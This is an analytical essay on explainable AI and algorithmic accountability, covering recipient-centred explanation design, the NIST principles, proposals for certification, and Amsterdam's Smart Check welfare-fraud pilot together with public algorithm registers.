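If a bank's explanations fail its customers and staff, the mildest response is to keep its methods and fit each explanation to the person who will use it. The bank could also give its loan officers evidence instead of recommendations, or switch to a model that people can understand. The most radical proposal is to stop explaining complex models to the public and have experts certify them instead.

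### Designing for a recipient and a purpose

Many organisations pick an explanation method first and then give everyone its output. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, suggest that designers start with the recipient and answer three questions in order:

1. **Who needs the explanation?** It may be a developer, an operator who uses the system at work, a validator such as an auditor, or a subject whom the decision affects. The designer notes what this person knows about the field and about AI, and what they want to do.
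2. **What needs explaining?** The designer chooses between one decision and the model in general, and between the effect of the inputs and the model's internal workings. The method also has to suit the available computing power and access to the model.
3. **How should the explanation reach them?** The options are numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools.

For the applicant who scored 28 and needed 40, the procedure might lead to these explanations:

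| | Applicant | Loan officer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Knows her own finances but not the formula, and wants to contest the refusal or qualify next time | Knows lending, and must decide whether to follow the score | Knows the law and some statistics, and must judge whether the bank treats applicants properly |
| **What** | The three figures the bank used, her score, the threshold, and changes that would have been enough | The records behind each figure, and a warning if the case is unusual | The formula, its error rates for different groups, and how often officers overrule it |
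| **How** | A dated letter in plain language, with the name of someone who can correct mistakes | A note beside the file, with links to the records | Documents, and a copy of the model to run on test cases |

Dhar and colleagues rate the field knowledge of subjects such as customers and patients as low, but an applicant may be the only person who knows that she paid on time. The letter explaining the decision should therefore list the figures so that she can check them.

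The procedure has not yet been tested with real users. The paper applies it to an imagined hospital, where a model predicts which heart failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days and a doctor has to decide whether to intervene. The three questions lead to a bar chart of SHAP attributions with a one-sentence summary. Both parts have flaws, so answering all three questions evidently does not guarantee a useful explanation. The chart gives low sodium an attribution of +0.18, but the doctor cannot tell from this whether raising the patient's sodium would lower her risk. The summary lists earlier readmissions as the third main reason, but the third in the chart is high blood pressure.

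The procedure also leaves the choice of explanation to the organisation, whose aims may differ from the recipient's. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. The bank deliberately does not tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. The explanation it gives is in plain language and suits somebody who wants to apply again. Dhar and colleagues recommend recording how each explanation was produced. These records could expose such selection if the bank also had to include the explanations it decided not to give.

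### Changing the workplace around the explanation

Even a well-designed explanation is useless to staff who have no power to act on it. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a framework for comparing what a system can do with what the people around it need. The idea of a sociotechnical gap comes from Mark Ackerman, who wrote in 2000 that designers should try to understand the gap because they can never close it completely.

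The framework has three technical topics (data, the model and its explanations) and three social ones (trust, the ability to act on explanations, and the organisation's values). A team starts with the topic closest to the problem, examines the current situation, and uses what it finds to choose the next topic. It returns to earlier topics when it learns something relevant to them, and recommends changes once further questions reveal nothing new.

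The topics came partly from work on Kuro, a system that recommended prices to a technology company's sales staff. Kuro had cost $5 million and was 90 per cent accurate. It displayed its confidence and the three most important inputs, yet only 10 per cent of the staff used it. New sellers felt unable to disagree with it, experienced ones thought they knew better, and anyone who overrode a price faced audits. Sellers wanted to see how colleagues had handled similar recommendations. The researchers asked them to record in a shared spreadsheet what they had done and why, and use of Kuro rose to 42 per cent. After the company built these notes into the software, use reached 87 per cent.

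Ehsan and colleagues then applied the framework at a security company, where only 2 per cent of analysts used Atlas, a tool that recommended changes to firewalls. The analysts all knew about a colleague who had lost her job after following one of its mistaken recommendations, and more detail about the model's inputs would not have removed their fear of the same outcome. The company renegotiated its supplier's liability, changed its training, and displayed colleagues' past decisions and their results next to the tool's explanations. Within a month, 93 per cent of analysts were using Atlas.

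Few studies of explainable AI report such large changes in real workplaces. But there was no comparison group, and the security company made several changes at once, so the figures do not show which changes worked. They also measure use, not whether people were right to rely on the AI. Seeing colleagues' decisions could also spread mistakes. A loan officer who sees that nine colleagues refused similar applicants may do the same, even if all nine followed the same faulty formula.

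Staff in a follow-up workshop liked the framework but complained that nobody knew who was responsible for each topic. One expected teams to end up "playing hot potato". The staff suggested giving most of the responsibility for a topic to the group with the most to lose if it went wrong, which in the loan refusal example would be the applicants, not bank employees.

### The four NIST principles

In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles that apply to any explainable system:

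- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand its explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect why the system produced an output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

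The principle about knowledge limits addresses a failure that better explanations would not fix. Suppose a self-employed woman applies for a loan. She has no employer, so the bank's formula gives her no points for time in the job and rejects her application. An explanation of that rejection could be clear and faithful, even though the formula should never have scored her. A system that followed the principle would pass her file to a loan officer. This differs from a chatbot stating the scope of an explanation, because here the model has reached its limit.

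The flat-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give the principle some support, since a warning about an unusual flat helped people correct the model's mistake. But someone has to identify unusual cases in advance. A model that has learned one hospital's testing schedule may make wrong predictions with high confidence at another hospital. The principles also do not specify how much confidence is enough, or what to do when an accurate explanation is too complicated to be meaningful.

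### Evidence instead of a recommendation

When a system recommends a decision, its user mainly has to accept or reject it, and an explanation of the recommendation keeps her attention on that one option. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which provides evidence for and against each of several options the user is considering and lets her decide without a recommendation.

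A loan officer might be choosing between approving a loan, refusing it, and offering a smaller one. The system could show her that a missed payment counts against approval, but it could not give her evidence about a smaller loan, because the bank's formula does not include loan size. The bank would first have to build a model that can provide evidence about every option its officers might consider.

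There is indirect evidence for this approach. In interviews cited by Bove and colleagues, doctors wanted alternative hypotheses more than attributions. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. They conclude that systems should make users stop and check, for example by asking why a recommendation might be wrong. The experiment also suggests that staff may resist such a system even if it improves their decisions.

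Evaluative AI also has the baseline problem. The applicant's income counts as evidence for approval if the system compares her with first-time applicants, but against it if the system compares her with approved customers. A loan officer who sees the evidence sorted under "for" and "against" may not realise that the sorting depends on a comparison somebody chose.

Evaluative AI's greatest drawback is that it needs a person with the time and skill to weigh the evidence. A hurried officer may read only the evidence for the option she already prefers. The proposal does not help an applicant refused by a fully automated system, because no person weighs the evidence in that decision.

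### Replacing the black box

Rudin's preference for interpretable models has a legal counterpart in Babic and Cohen's *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), which argues that post-hoc explanations cannot do what lawmakers want from them. People ask for reasons to plan what to do next and to learn why a decision was actually made. According to Babic and Cohen, a post-hoc explanation often helps with neither, because it comes from a second model that only imitates the one that made the decision.

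One illustration is a fictional law school that admits students on their college grades and admission test scores. On invented data for 150 applicants, a linear formula makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that closely matches the network's curved boundary for average students. For a student with a high test score of 175, the line gives a required grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires about 3.4, so she could spend a year raising her grades to the level the line gives and be refused again.

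LIME, the method Babic and Cohen mainly discuss, would fit a new line for each student, which they think makes matters worse. Two rejected students could receive different lines, each of which would have admitted the other student. If they compared them, they would see that the school had not given both of them the rule it applied. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design", and compare the method to a court clerk who does not know why a judge refused a prisoner parole. The clerk notices that everyone released that morning had a high school diploma, and tells the prisoner that this was the reason.

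They conclude that the law should not demand explanations of this kind, and that lawmakers should instead face the choice between a model people can understand and one that may be more accurate.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues instead that citizens are owed a justification, meaning a reason that the community's rules allow, even if that reason did not produce the decision. A bank could then cite a low income even if its model had relied on something else. Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask for a reason want the one that made the difference. They imagine a man whose date rejects him for being under six feet tall and is soon seeing someone shorter. Learning that height is a permissible reason would not console him. Their reply is convincing for contested decisions, because an applicant cannot expose an unlawful reason if the bank may substitute a lawful one. It also fits the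 EU court's demand for the procedure and principles "actually applied".

Other parts of their argument go too far. Reasons can vary from person to person and still be sincere. Even the bank's simple formula may refuse one customer mainly because of missed payments and another because of a low income. Also, not every post-hoc method imitates the model. If the bank has checked a counterfactual by running the model, it is true of that model, however complicated the model is. Babic and Cohen grant that letting people try different inputs has limited benefits, but they direct their criticism at methods like LIME.

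Their example also gives little evidence of how much less accurate an interpretable model would be. They generated the students' marks from bell curves with different averages for strong and weak candidates. If the marks vary in the same way within both groups, statistical theory implies that a straight line is the best possible boundary between them, so the network's three fewer mistakes would be due to chance.

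Interpretability also depends on the reader. Babic and Cohen note that some authors count logistic regression as interpretable although its weights act on the logarithm of the odds.

### Certification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues would stop giving end users post-hoc explanations of complex models. They do not object to interpretable models, and they want developers to keep analysing black boxes to find faults. For everyone else, they propose that experts verify a system's outputs. Like Rozario and Čevora, they compare such systems to drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, such as paracetamol. Patients can rely on these drugs because they trust their doctors and pharmacists.

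Their plan has eight parts:

1. Build feedback from human experts into the system.
2. Develop interfaces that adapt to what those experts need.
3. Design the training data together with them.
4. Agree on standard tests for each field.
5. Set up panels of experts to review systems.
6. Issue certificates that document performance under controlled conditions.
7. Audit the accuracy of predictions in different settings.
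8. Create networks in which qualified experts can challenge the outputs.

Audits in different settings are essential. Afroogh and colleagues mention a model for detecting sepsis that relied on patterns in the hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease. Tests at the same hospital might have missed this because the workflow would have been the same.

They also consider systems in which several language models work together and choose tools as they go. An explanation written afterwards is likely to oversimplify what happened, so they recommend tamper-resistant logs of what the models did. An investigator could use such a log to find the step that went wrong, even if nobody could explain why the model took it.

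Afroogh and colleagues reject the compromise of keeping the explanations and having experts check them, because approving an unfaithful explanation would only produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". They are right about unfaithful explanations, but an expert with access to the model could also identify and withhold them.

The case for certification rests mostly on evidence against explanations, such as studies in which explanations failed to protect people from an AI system's mistakes. This evidence does not show that panels and certificates would do better. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that experts have their own biases, that reviews could delay useful systems, and that powerful interests could take control of the process. People without access to a certified expert might also be disadvantaged.

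### Judging systems by their outcomes

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) reaches a similar position through philosophy. It starts from the purposes of explanations, which are to let people check whether a decision was fair, keep control over their own lives, and detect wider harm to society. Knowing which factor made a difference is often not enough for these purposes. For example, a bank may refuse an applicant a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. Such a history could matter because it is a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because it goes with being rich. The applicant needs to know which before she can judge whether the refusal was fair.

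Taylor thinks this amounts to asking for the system's reasons, of the kind a person has. An automated system may not have any, and the company that uses it often keeps its own reasons secret. She therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their effects. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to object to it, however it works internally. For example, when calculated grades replaced exams for many British school students in 2020, students from underperforming schools received lower grades, and people could see the injustice in those results.

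But a law can require companies to give their reasons, and the bank's managers know, or can find out, why they let the formula count job tenure. Taylor accepts that asking a company for its reasons would make sense if the company became more open. People can also look at the same outcomes and still disagree about fairness. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute agreed on the outcomes but disagreed about which errors mattered. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness and individual autonomy.

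### Must an explanation be too deep or too superficial?

The case for giving up on explanations depends heavily on what Afroogh and colleagues call the deep-superficial paradox, which holds that no explanation of a complex model can be both truthful and useful. An explanation that captures how the model works will be too complicated for most people, while one that most people can follow will leave out or distort how the model works.

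They support this with a formal argument. Call the black box M₁ and the model that explains it M₂. If M₂ matches M₁ completely and faithfully, people can understand M₁, so it is no longer a black box and needs no explaining. If M₂ does not match, people need a third model, M₃, to explain how M₁ and M₂ are related. If M₃ is also incomplete, they need M₄, and so on without end.

Neither half of the formal argument is sound. If the bank found a short formula that matched its neural network in every case, it could use the formula instead. Making the black box unnecessary would be a success rather than a contradiction. If the match is imperfect, the bank can run both models on a sample of applicants and report how often they agree, say in 96 cases out of 100. It can also check whether they agree about the person asking for the explanation. Agreement on results would not prove that the two models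 work in the same way, but it would help people judge how far to rely on M₂, and the bank would not need M₃ to measure it.

An explanation can leave things out without saying anything false, so the paradox is not a strict dilemma. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, enters an income of €4,200 for the applicant, and sees that the network approves her. The bank can then truthfully tell her, "With €4,200 a month and everything else the same, this model would have approved you." This explanation is simple and, although far from complete, she did not ask for a complete account.

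Models become harder to explain by degrees as their complexity grows, but the difficulty also depends on the question. If each input can take ten values, a model with three inputs has 1,000 possible cases and a model with 20 inputs has 10²⁰. Checking one counterfactual takes a single run of either model, but even a book may be too short to describe how the larger one treats everyone. The counterfactuals for Rotterdam's welfare model that changed dozens of inputs could be perfectly faithful to the model and still be useless to anyone on benefits. Afroogh and colleagues have good reason to distrust short accounts of how such a model works in general, but not every short statement about one of its decisions.

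### What a certificate cannot tell one applicant

Suppose independent experts certify that the bank's formula decides 90 in 100 applications correctly. The certificate is useful to a regulator and to anyone choosing a bank. But the applicant wants to know whether hers is one of the other ten, and she can't learn that from the certificate.

Suppose also that a clerk entered her time in the job as two years instead of five. Her correct score is 30 + 20 − 10 = 40, so she should have got the loan. The certificate is still valid, because the formula was applied correctly to the number entered. An audit of outcomes might not reveal the error, since one mistake among thousands of applications hardly affects the averages. The applicant would see the mistake at once if her letter stated that the bank had counted two years.

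Afroogh and colleagues could reply that experts would verify individual outputs as well as the system. That works best where an expert can check the answer independently, as when a doctor orders another test. A loan officer cannot test whether a customer will repay, and she would be reading the same file as the system, with the same typing error. She also works for the bank, whereas the comparison with medicine assumes an expert who is on the patient's side.

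To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know which figures the bank used, what would have changed the result, and who has the power to correct it. The bank can take the figures from its records and test changes to them on the model it used. It does not need a second model that imitates the first, so it can give her this information even if Afroogh and colleagues are right about post-hoc explanations.

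## Proposals that rest trust on values and institutions

Even with a perfect refusal letter, someone has to decide whether time in a job should count at all, and someone has to reopen the case when the applicant finds a mistake. De Bruijn and colleagues propose seven strategies governments could use, focused on these people and procedures, either alongside explainable AI or instead of it. They had not tested any of the strategies in practice.

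### The seven strategies

Suppose again that a city uses the bank's formula to decide which residents in debt receive a low-interest loan.

1. **Explain the decision, not only the AI.** An officer who refuses a loan has to defend the refusal herself, just as a judge has to justify a verdict whatever a risk score recommends. "You scored 28" would no longer be enough, so she has a reason to examine the score before she follows it. She could still follow it blindly and think of a respectable reason afterwards.
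2. **Negotiate the algorithm.** The city, its residents and the groups that represent them agree on what the formula may take into account and which decisions it may make. This deals with disputes over purpose, such as whether to favour residents who will repay or those in greatest need. But some disputes have no solution that everyone accepts, and people in debt may not have time for meetings.
3. **Explain how people designed it.** The city publishes who took part, what they disagreed about and why they settled on this formula. Experts can add a leaflet, like the one in a box of medicine, that lists the risks and the uses to avoid. A resident could then find out why job tenure counts, though she may still think the reason is a bad one.
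4. **Build institutions that can check it.** A regulator gets the power to audit the formula, or a review committee acts as a counterweight to its developers. Residents no longer have to take the city's word that it uses the formula it describes. But inspectors need money, access and independence, and they may arrive late.
5. **Compare competing algorithms and datasets.** The city runs a second model, built from separately collected data, and hands the case to a person if the two disagree. A resident's loan then depends less on the quirks of one model, but both models may make the same mistake.
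6. **Design for stated values.** The city decides which values the formula must respect, leaves out inputs such as age and race, and tests whether they influence the results anyway. The aim is to avoid repeating past discrimination. The city still has to choose when two values conflict.
7. **Let professionals challenge the output.** Officers and the formula judge the same applications separately, and the city investigates where they differ. This preserves knowledge that the formula lacks, such as which local factory has just closed. A difference does not show who was right, and officers have prejudices of their own.

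Parts of the list already exist. Amsterdam has an "ethical leaflet" to help professionals use algorithms responsibly, according to the Dutch government website NL Digital Government. In one case, inspection came late. *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (Dutch News, 2026) reports that justice ministry inspectors criticised algorithms the service had used to judge whether prisoners would reoffend.

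De Bruijn and colleagues expect governments to combine several strategies, for example a negotiated algorithm with institutional checks and regular challenges from professionals. They offer little guidance on which combinations suit which problems, and warn that the strategies may take a lot of time and money. The order also matters, because a city can add an auditor to a system it already runs but has to negotiate a system's purpose before anyone builds it.

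### Leaving out sex, age or race

Value-sensitive design, an idea from the computer scientist Batya Friedman, means deciding from the start which values a system must respect. A city that wants to treat men and women equally might begin by deleting each applicant's sex from the file, but other inputs often carry the same information.

Two hypothetical residents each earn €2,800 a month and have missed no payments. The man has been in his job for four years, so he scores 28 + 16 = 44 and gets a loan. The woman returned to work two years ago after raising a child, so she scores 28 + 8 = 36 and the city refuses her. If women take such breaks more often than men, job tenure is a proxy that partly stands in for sex, which is not an input. De Bruijn and colleagues make the same point about COMPAS, whose developers left out race but kept other variables that reflect it.

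The city could delete tenure too. But if women there also earn less on average, income is another proxy, and deleting it as well might leave the city with nothing to predict repayment from.

Deleting an attribute can also make discrimination harder to find. To test whether the formula disadvantages women, the city has to know which applicants are women. It can keep that information out of the formula and store it separately for testing. Testing for equal treatment by ethnic origin, however, requires applicants to give up some privacy, because the city has to ask for information that many would rather not tell a government.

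Sometimes including the missing attribute would have made the formula fairer. Suppose women with two years in a job repay as reliably as men with four. A formula that included sex could allow for this, much as the blood-test model allowed for the time of day. But a man and a woman with identical records would then get different scores, which many people would call discrimination. The city has to choose between treating identical records the same and treating equally reliable people the same, and naming "equality" as the value to protect doesn't settle that choice.

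### When two models agree

The case for competing algorithms is that a decision is probably correct if two independent models reach it. That depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each recommend the right decision on 80 of 100 loan applications. Because they can only recommend approval or refusal, they agree whenever both are wrong.

| Out of 100 applications | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Identical errors |
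|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 64 | 75 | 80 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| Both models wrong | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 94% | 83% | 80% |

Agreement between models is strong evidence if their errors are independent. Models that share most of their errors agree far more often, but the city learns almost nothing more from their agreement than it would from one model. Frequent agreement can therefore indicate shared errors rather than quality.

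Handing disputed cases to a person also helps less when errors are mostly shared. If an officer got 80 per cent of the disputed cases right, the city would decide about 90 cases in 100 correctly with independent errors, but only 83 with mostly shared ones. The gain might be smaller still, because disputed cases are probably harder than average.

Two models can make the same errors if they read the same file, which may contain a clerk's typing mistake, or if they learn the same prejudices from the same past decisions. Even separately collected data can share a flaw, for instance if two police forces each record more crime in the districts they patrol most. De Bruijn and colleagues warn that agreement between models may create a false feeling of trust. A city can check for shared errors by running both models on old cases whose outcomes it knows. In the example above, independent models would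 both be wrong in about four cases out of 100, so 15 would strongly suggest shared errors.

Disagreement between versions of a model can be more useful than agreement. *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a study from Delft University of Technology, rebuilt Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and found that small changes to the inputs or their weights could substantially alter its bias. A city that compared several versions before choosing one would at least know that the choice mattered. But the comparison could not settle the two councillors' dispute about what the city should try to predict.

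### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried versions of several strategies at once with Smart Check, a model for choosing which social assistance applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, the year a scandal broke over a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

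Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). Before the project, caseworkers decided which applications looked suspicious and passed them to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model would select fewer people for investigation and find more mistakes, and thought this would save €2.4 million a year.

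The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable additive model like the one in Kaur and colleagues' study. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The city learned whom the model would select by mistake only when it ran the model on about a year's applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows results for the first version of the model, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

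| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on most of these measures, but a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. As in the COMPAS dispute, somebody had to decide which errors mattered most. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden every group equally.

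That choice is defensible, but it does not treat innocent people equally. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had reduced wrongful flags to 13.7 per cent of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one.

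The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among cases that had not needed it. The difference almost disappeared, but the gap between groups in the share of flags that were mistaken grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents.

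Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. That is slightly too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

### The council that said no

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Members were sceptical. One, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that they wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

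The city cut the number of inputs and removed age, which the council considered discriminatory, but continued the project. The people affected could influence the contents of the model but not whether it existed, so this was consultation rather than the negotiation that de Bruijn and colleagues have in mind. An explanation could not have won the council over, because its members knew what data the model used and objected to the city using the model on welfare applicants at all.

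### What the pilot found

The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed, and it was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

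The excess of flags probably arose because the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and it shows that a correction can work on one set of applications and fail on the next.

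The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false alarms. The published accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model, which a fair comparison would require. Lighthouse Reports published its figures and method, so its account is easier to check. According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project for that reason in November 2023.

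The journalists could check the model because Amsterdam allowed it. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind that Lighthouse knows of. Other outsiders could use the same method to audit systems without seeing personal data. It requires some trust, because officials could alter the totals and Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

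Stopping Smart Check did not make the selection of applicants fair, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, and the city's own tests had shown that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city knew about this bias only because it had compared the caseworkers with the model, much as de Bruijn and colleagues recommend in their strategy for professionals. It promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

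### What public registers leave out

Smart Check is listed in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register under the title *Researchworthiness*. The page marks the model as out of use but still lists the advantages the city expected, including more equal treatment of different groups and better judgement than a staff member's. It omits the pilot's results and the city's reason for stopping. The city last changed the page in September 2025, almost two years after the alderman's decision. A resident who read it would get the opposite impression of the model from the one the journalists' tests give.

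Registers generally contain more information about a system's purpose than about how to challenge it. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it, but only the American one had a field for appeals. Two had a field for risks, two for the legal basis and two for external evaluation. The American register had fields for 21 of the 23 kinds of information the researchers looked for, but officials filled in a given field in only 55 per cent of records on average, and many records omitted the appeal process.

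Registers are also incomplete. Das and Guha compared the Dutch national register's 1,507 records with 168 from a European database and could match only nine. Different names and definitions may hide some matches, but anyone who relied on a single source would probably miss systems. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews earlier research in which more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. It also cites critics who call registers "ethics theater", partly because the first ones, in Amsterdam and Helsinki, covered mostly uncontroversial systems and left out welfare fraud detection.

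The organisation that uses a system usually writes its register entry, and nobody has to verify it. *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve*, by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), called for mandatory registration by government bodies. Mandatory registration would fill some gaps, but it would not make the entries accurate. The government's target of 1,600 entries in 2026 also rewards quantity, although the ministry wants better entries too.

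Algorithm registers may do more good inside government than outside it. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) concludes that they are a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. To fill in the form, officials have to ask what a system's legal basis is and how they manage its risks. That could prevent some harm even if no citizen reads the entry. It is still a weak basis for public trust, because citizens cannot see whether the exercise changed anything.

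### Following a complaint through the system

Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed. They can use it only if they know it exists. In a Dutch survey from April 2026, reported in PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*, nearly two in five respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention in important automated decisions.

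De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined what happens to people who do complain. They studied Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare to help caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies. Eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations took part in interviews or workshops, and six of them drew maps of how the system and its safeguards fit together. The researchers combined the maps with a method from safety engineering that looks for ways in which safeguards can fail. One chain of failures runs as follows:

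1. A resident's official record is out of date, and Avola wrongly recommends refusing her benefits.
2. The caseworker assumes that a tool which merely applies the law must be right, and refuses her.
3. She complains, and the city passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for her case.
4. The city deals with her complaint on its own and never adds it to similar ones, so nobody notices the pattern or asks the developer to correct it.
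5. She goes to the ombudsman, who cannot find out from the city's documents how the developers tested the rules.

This scenario is hypothetical, but the researchers found some of its elements in the city's documents. The register recorded that the city had carried out a rights assessment and a privacy assessment, but not who took part or what the assessments found. The rights assessment gave no error rate for Avola and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a number, nobody outside the city can test that claim.

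The participants noticed different gaps. Civil society staff asked whether the assessments still applied to the current version of the software. Staff from the ombudsman's office cared more about how the tool affected people than about how it worked, and one said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". These differences are a reason to include outsiders. However, the study included no benefit recipients, relying instead on organisations that could speak for them. Such organisations have expertise that most recipients lack, but Amsterdam's experience suggests that recipients may raise a more basic objection than the experts.

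The main weakness of the city's loan scheme would probably be that it handles each complaint separately. Suppose a factory closes and 40 of its former workers, now in new jobs, apply for loans. The formula gives them almost no points for tenure, and the city refuses them all. Five complain, and a sympathetic officer approves their loans. The other 35 still have no loan, and the formula will lead the city to refuse the next group too. To prevent this, somebody has to record why each complaint succeeded, look for other people in the same position, and have the authority to change the formula.

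### When good procedure serves a doubtful policy

Parts of Amsterdam's participation process looked like a formality. The city went ahead with the pilot against welfare recipients' advice, and elected councillors learned of it only in the month it was due to start. In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council, which had spoken for welfare recipients about Smart Check, after an evaluation found that the participation system was not working properly (Amsterdam City Council, 2024).

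Consultation still led the city to remove age from the model, and it put on record an objection that critics could return to when the pilot disappointed. Giving recipients a veto would also be hard to justify, because welfare policy concerns other residents too. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed. It would have been better for elected councillors to hear the recipients' objections and vote before the city spent years on the model. They could then have rejected the idea itself, and if they had approved it, residents would have known whom to hold responsible.

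Oversight also costs money. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a councillor, asked whether the city could have hired people to talk to residents instead. But an untested system can do serious harm, and the childcare benefits scandal cost families and the state far more than Amsterdam spent. That risk justifies the testing, though not necessarily the project. Systems that can do less harm need less oversight, so a city does not need a citizens' panel to predict which bins need emptying.

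Worse, careful procedure may make a bad policy look respectable. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said it had used every tool that the responsible AI movement recommends and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Each approval made it easier to continue. By the time of the pilot, the city could point to a bias test, a human rights assessment and the support of its outside consultants.

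In the city's defence, the same procedure produced the evidence that ended the project, so it was not purely ceremonial. Groot Wassink had made preventing discrimination a condition and kept to it, although members of the team wanted another year or so to improve the model.

Yet the condition covered only discrimination. If the model had passed, the city could have kept scoring every applicant without answering the Participation Council's complaint that this was disproportionate. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to social assistance but had not applied for it. The bias tests could not have settled that question, because they were designed on the assumption that the city would search for wrongful claims.
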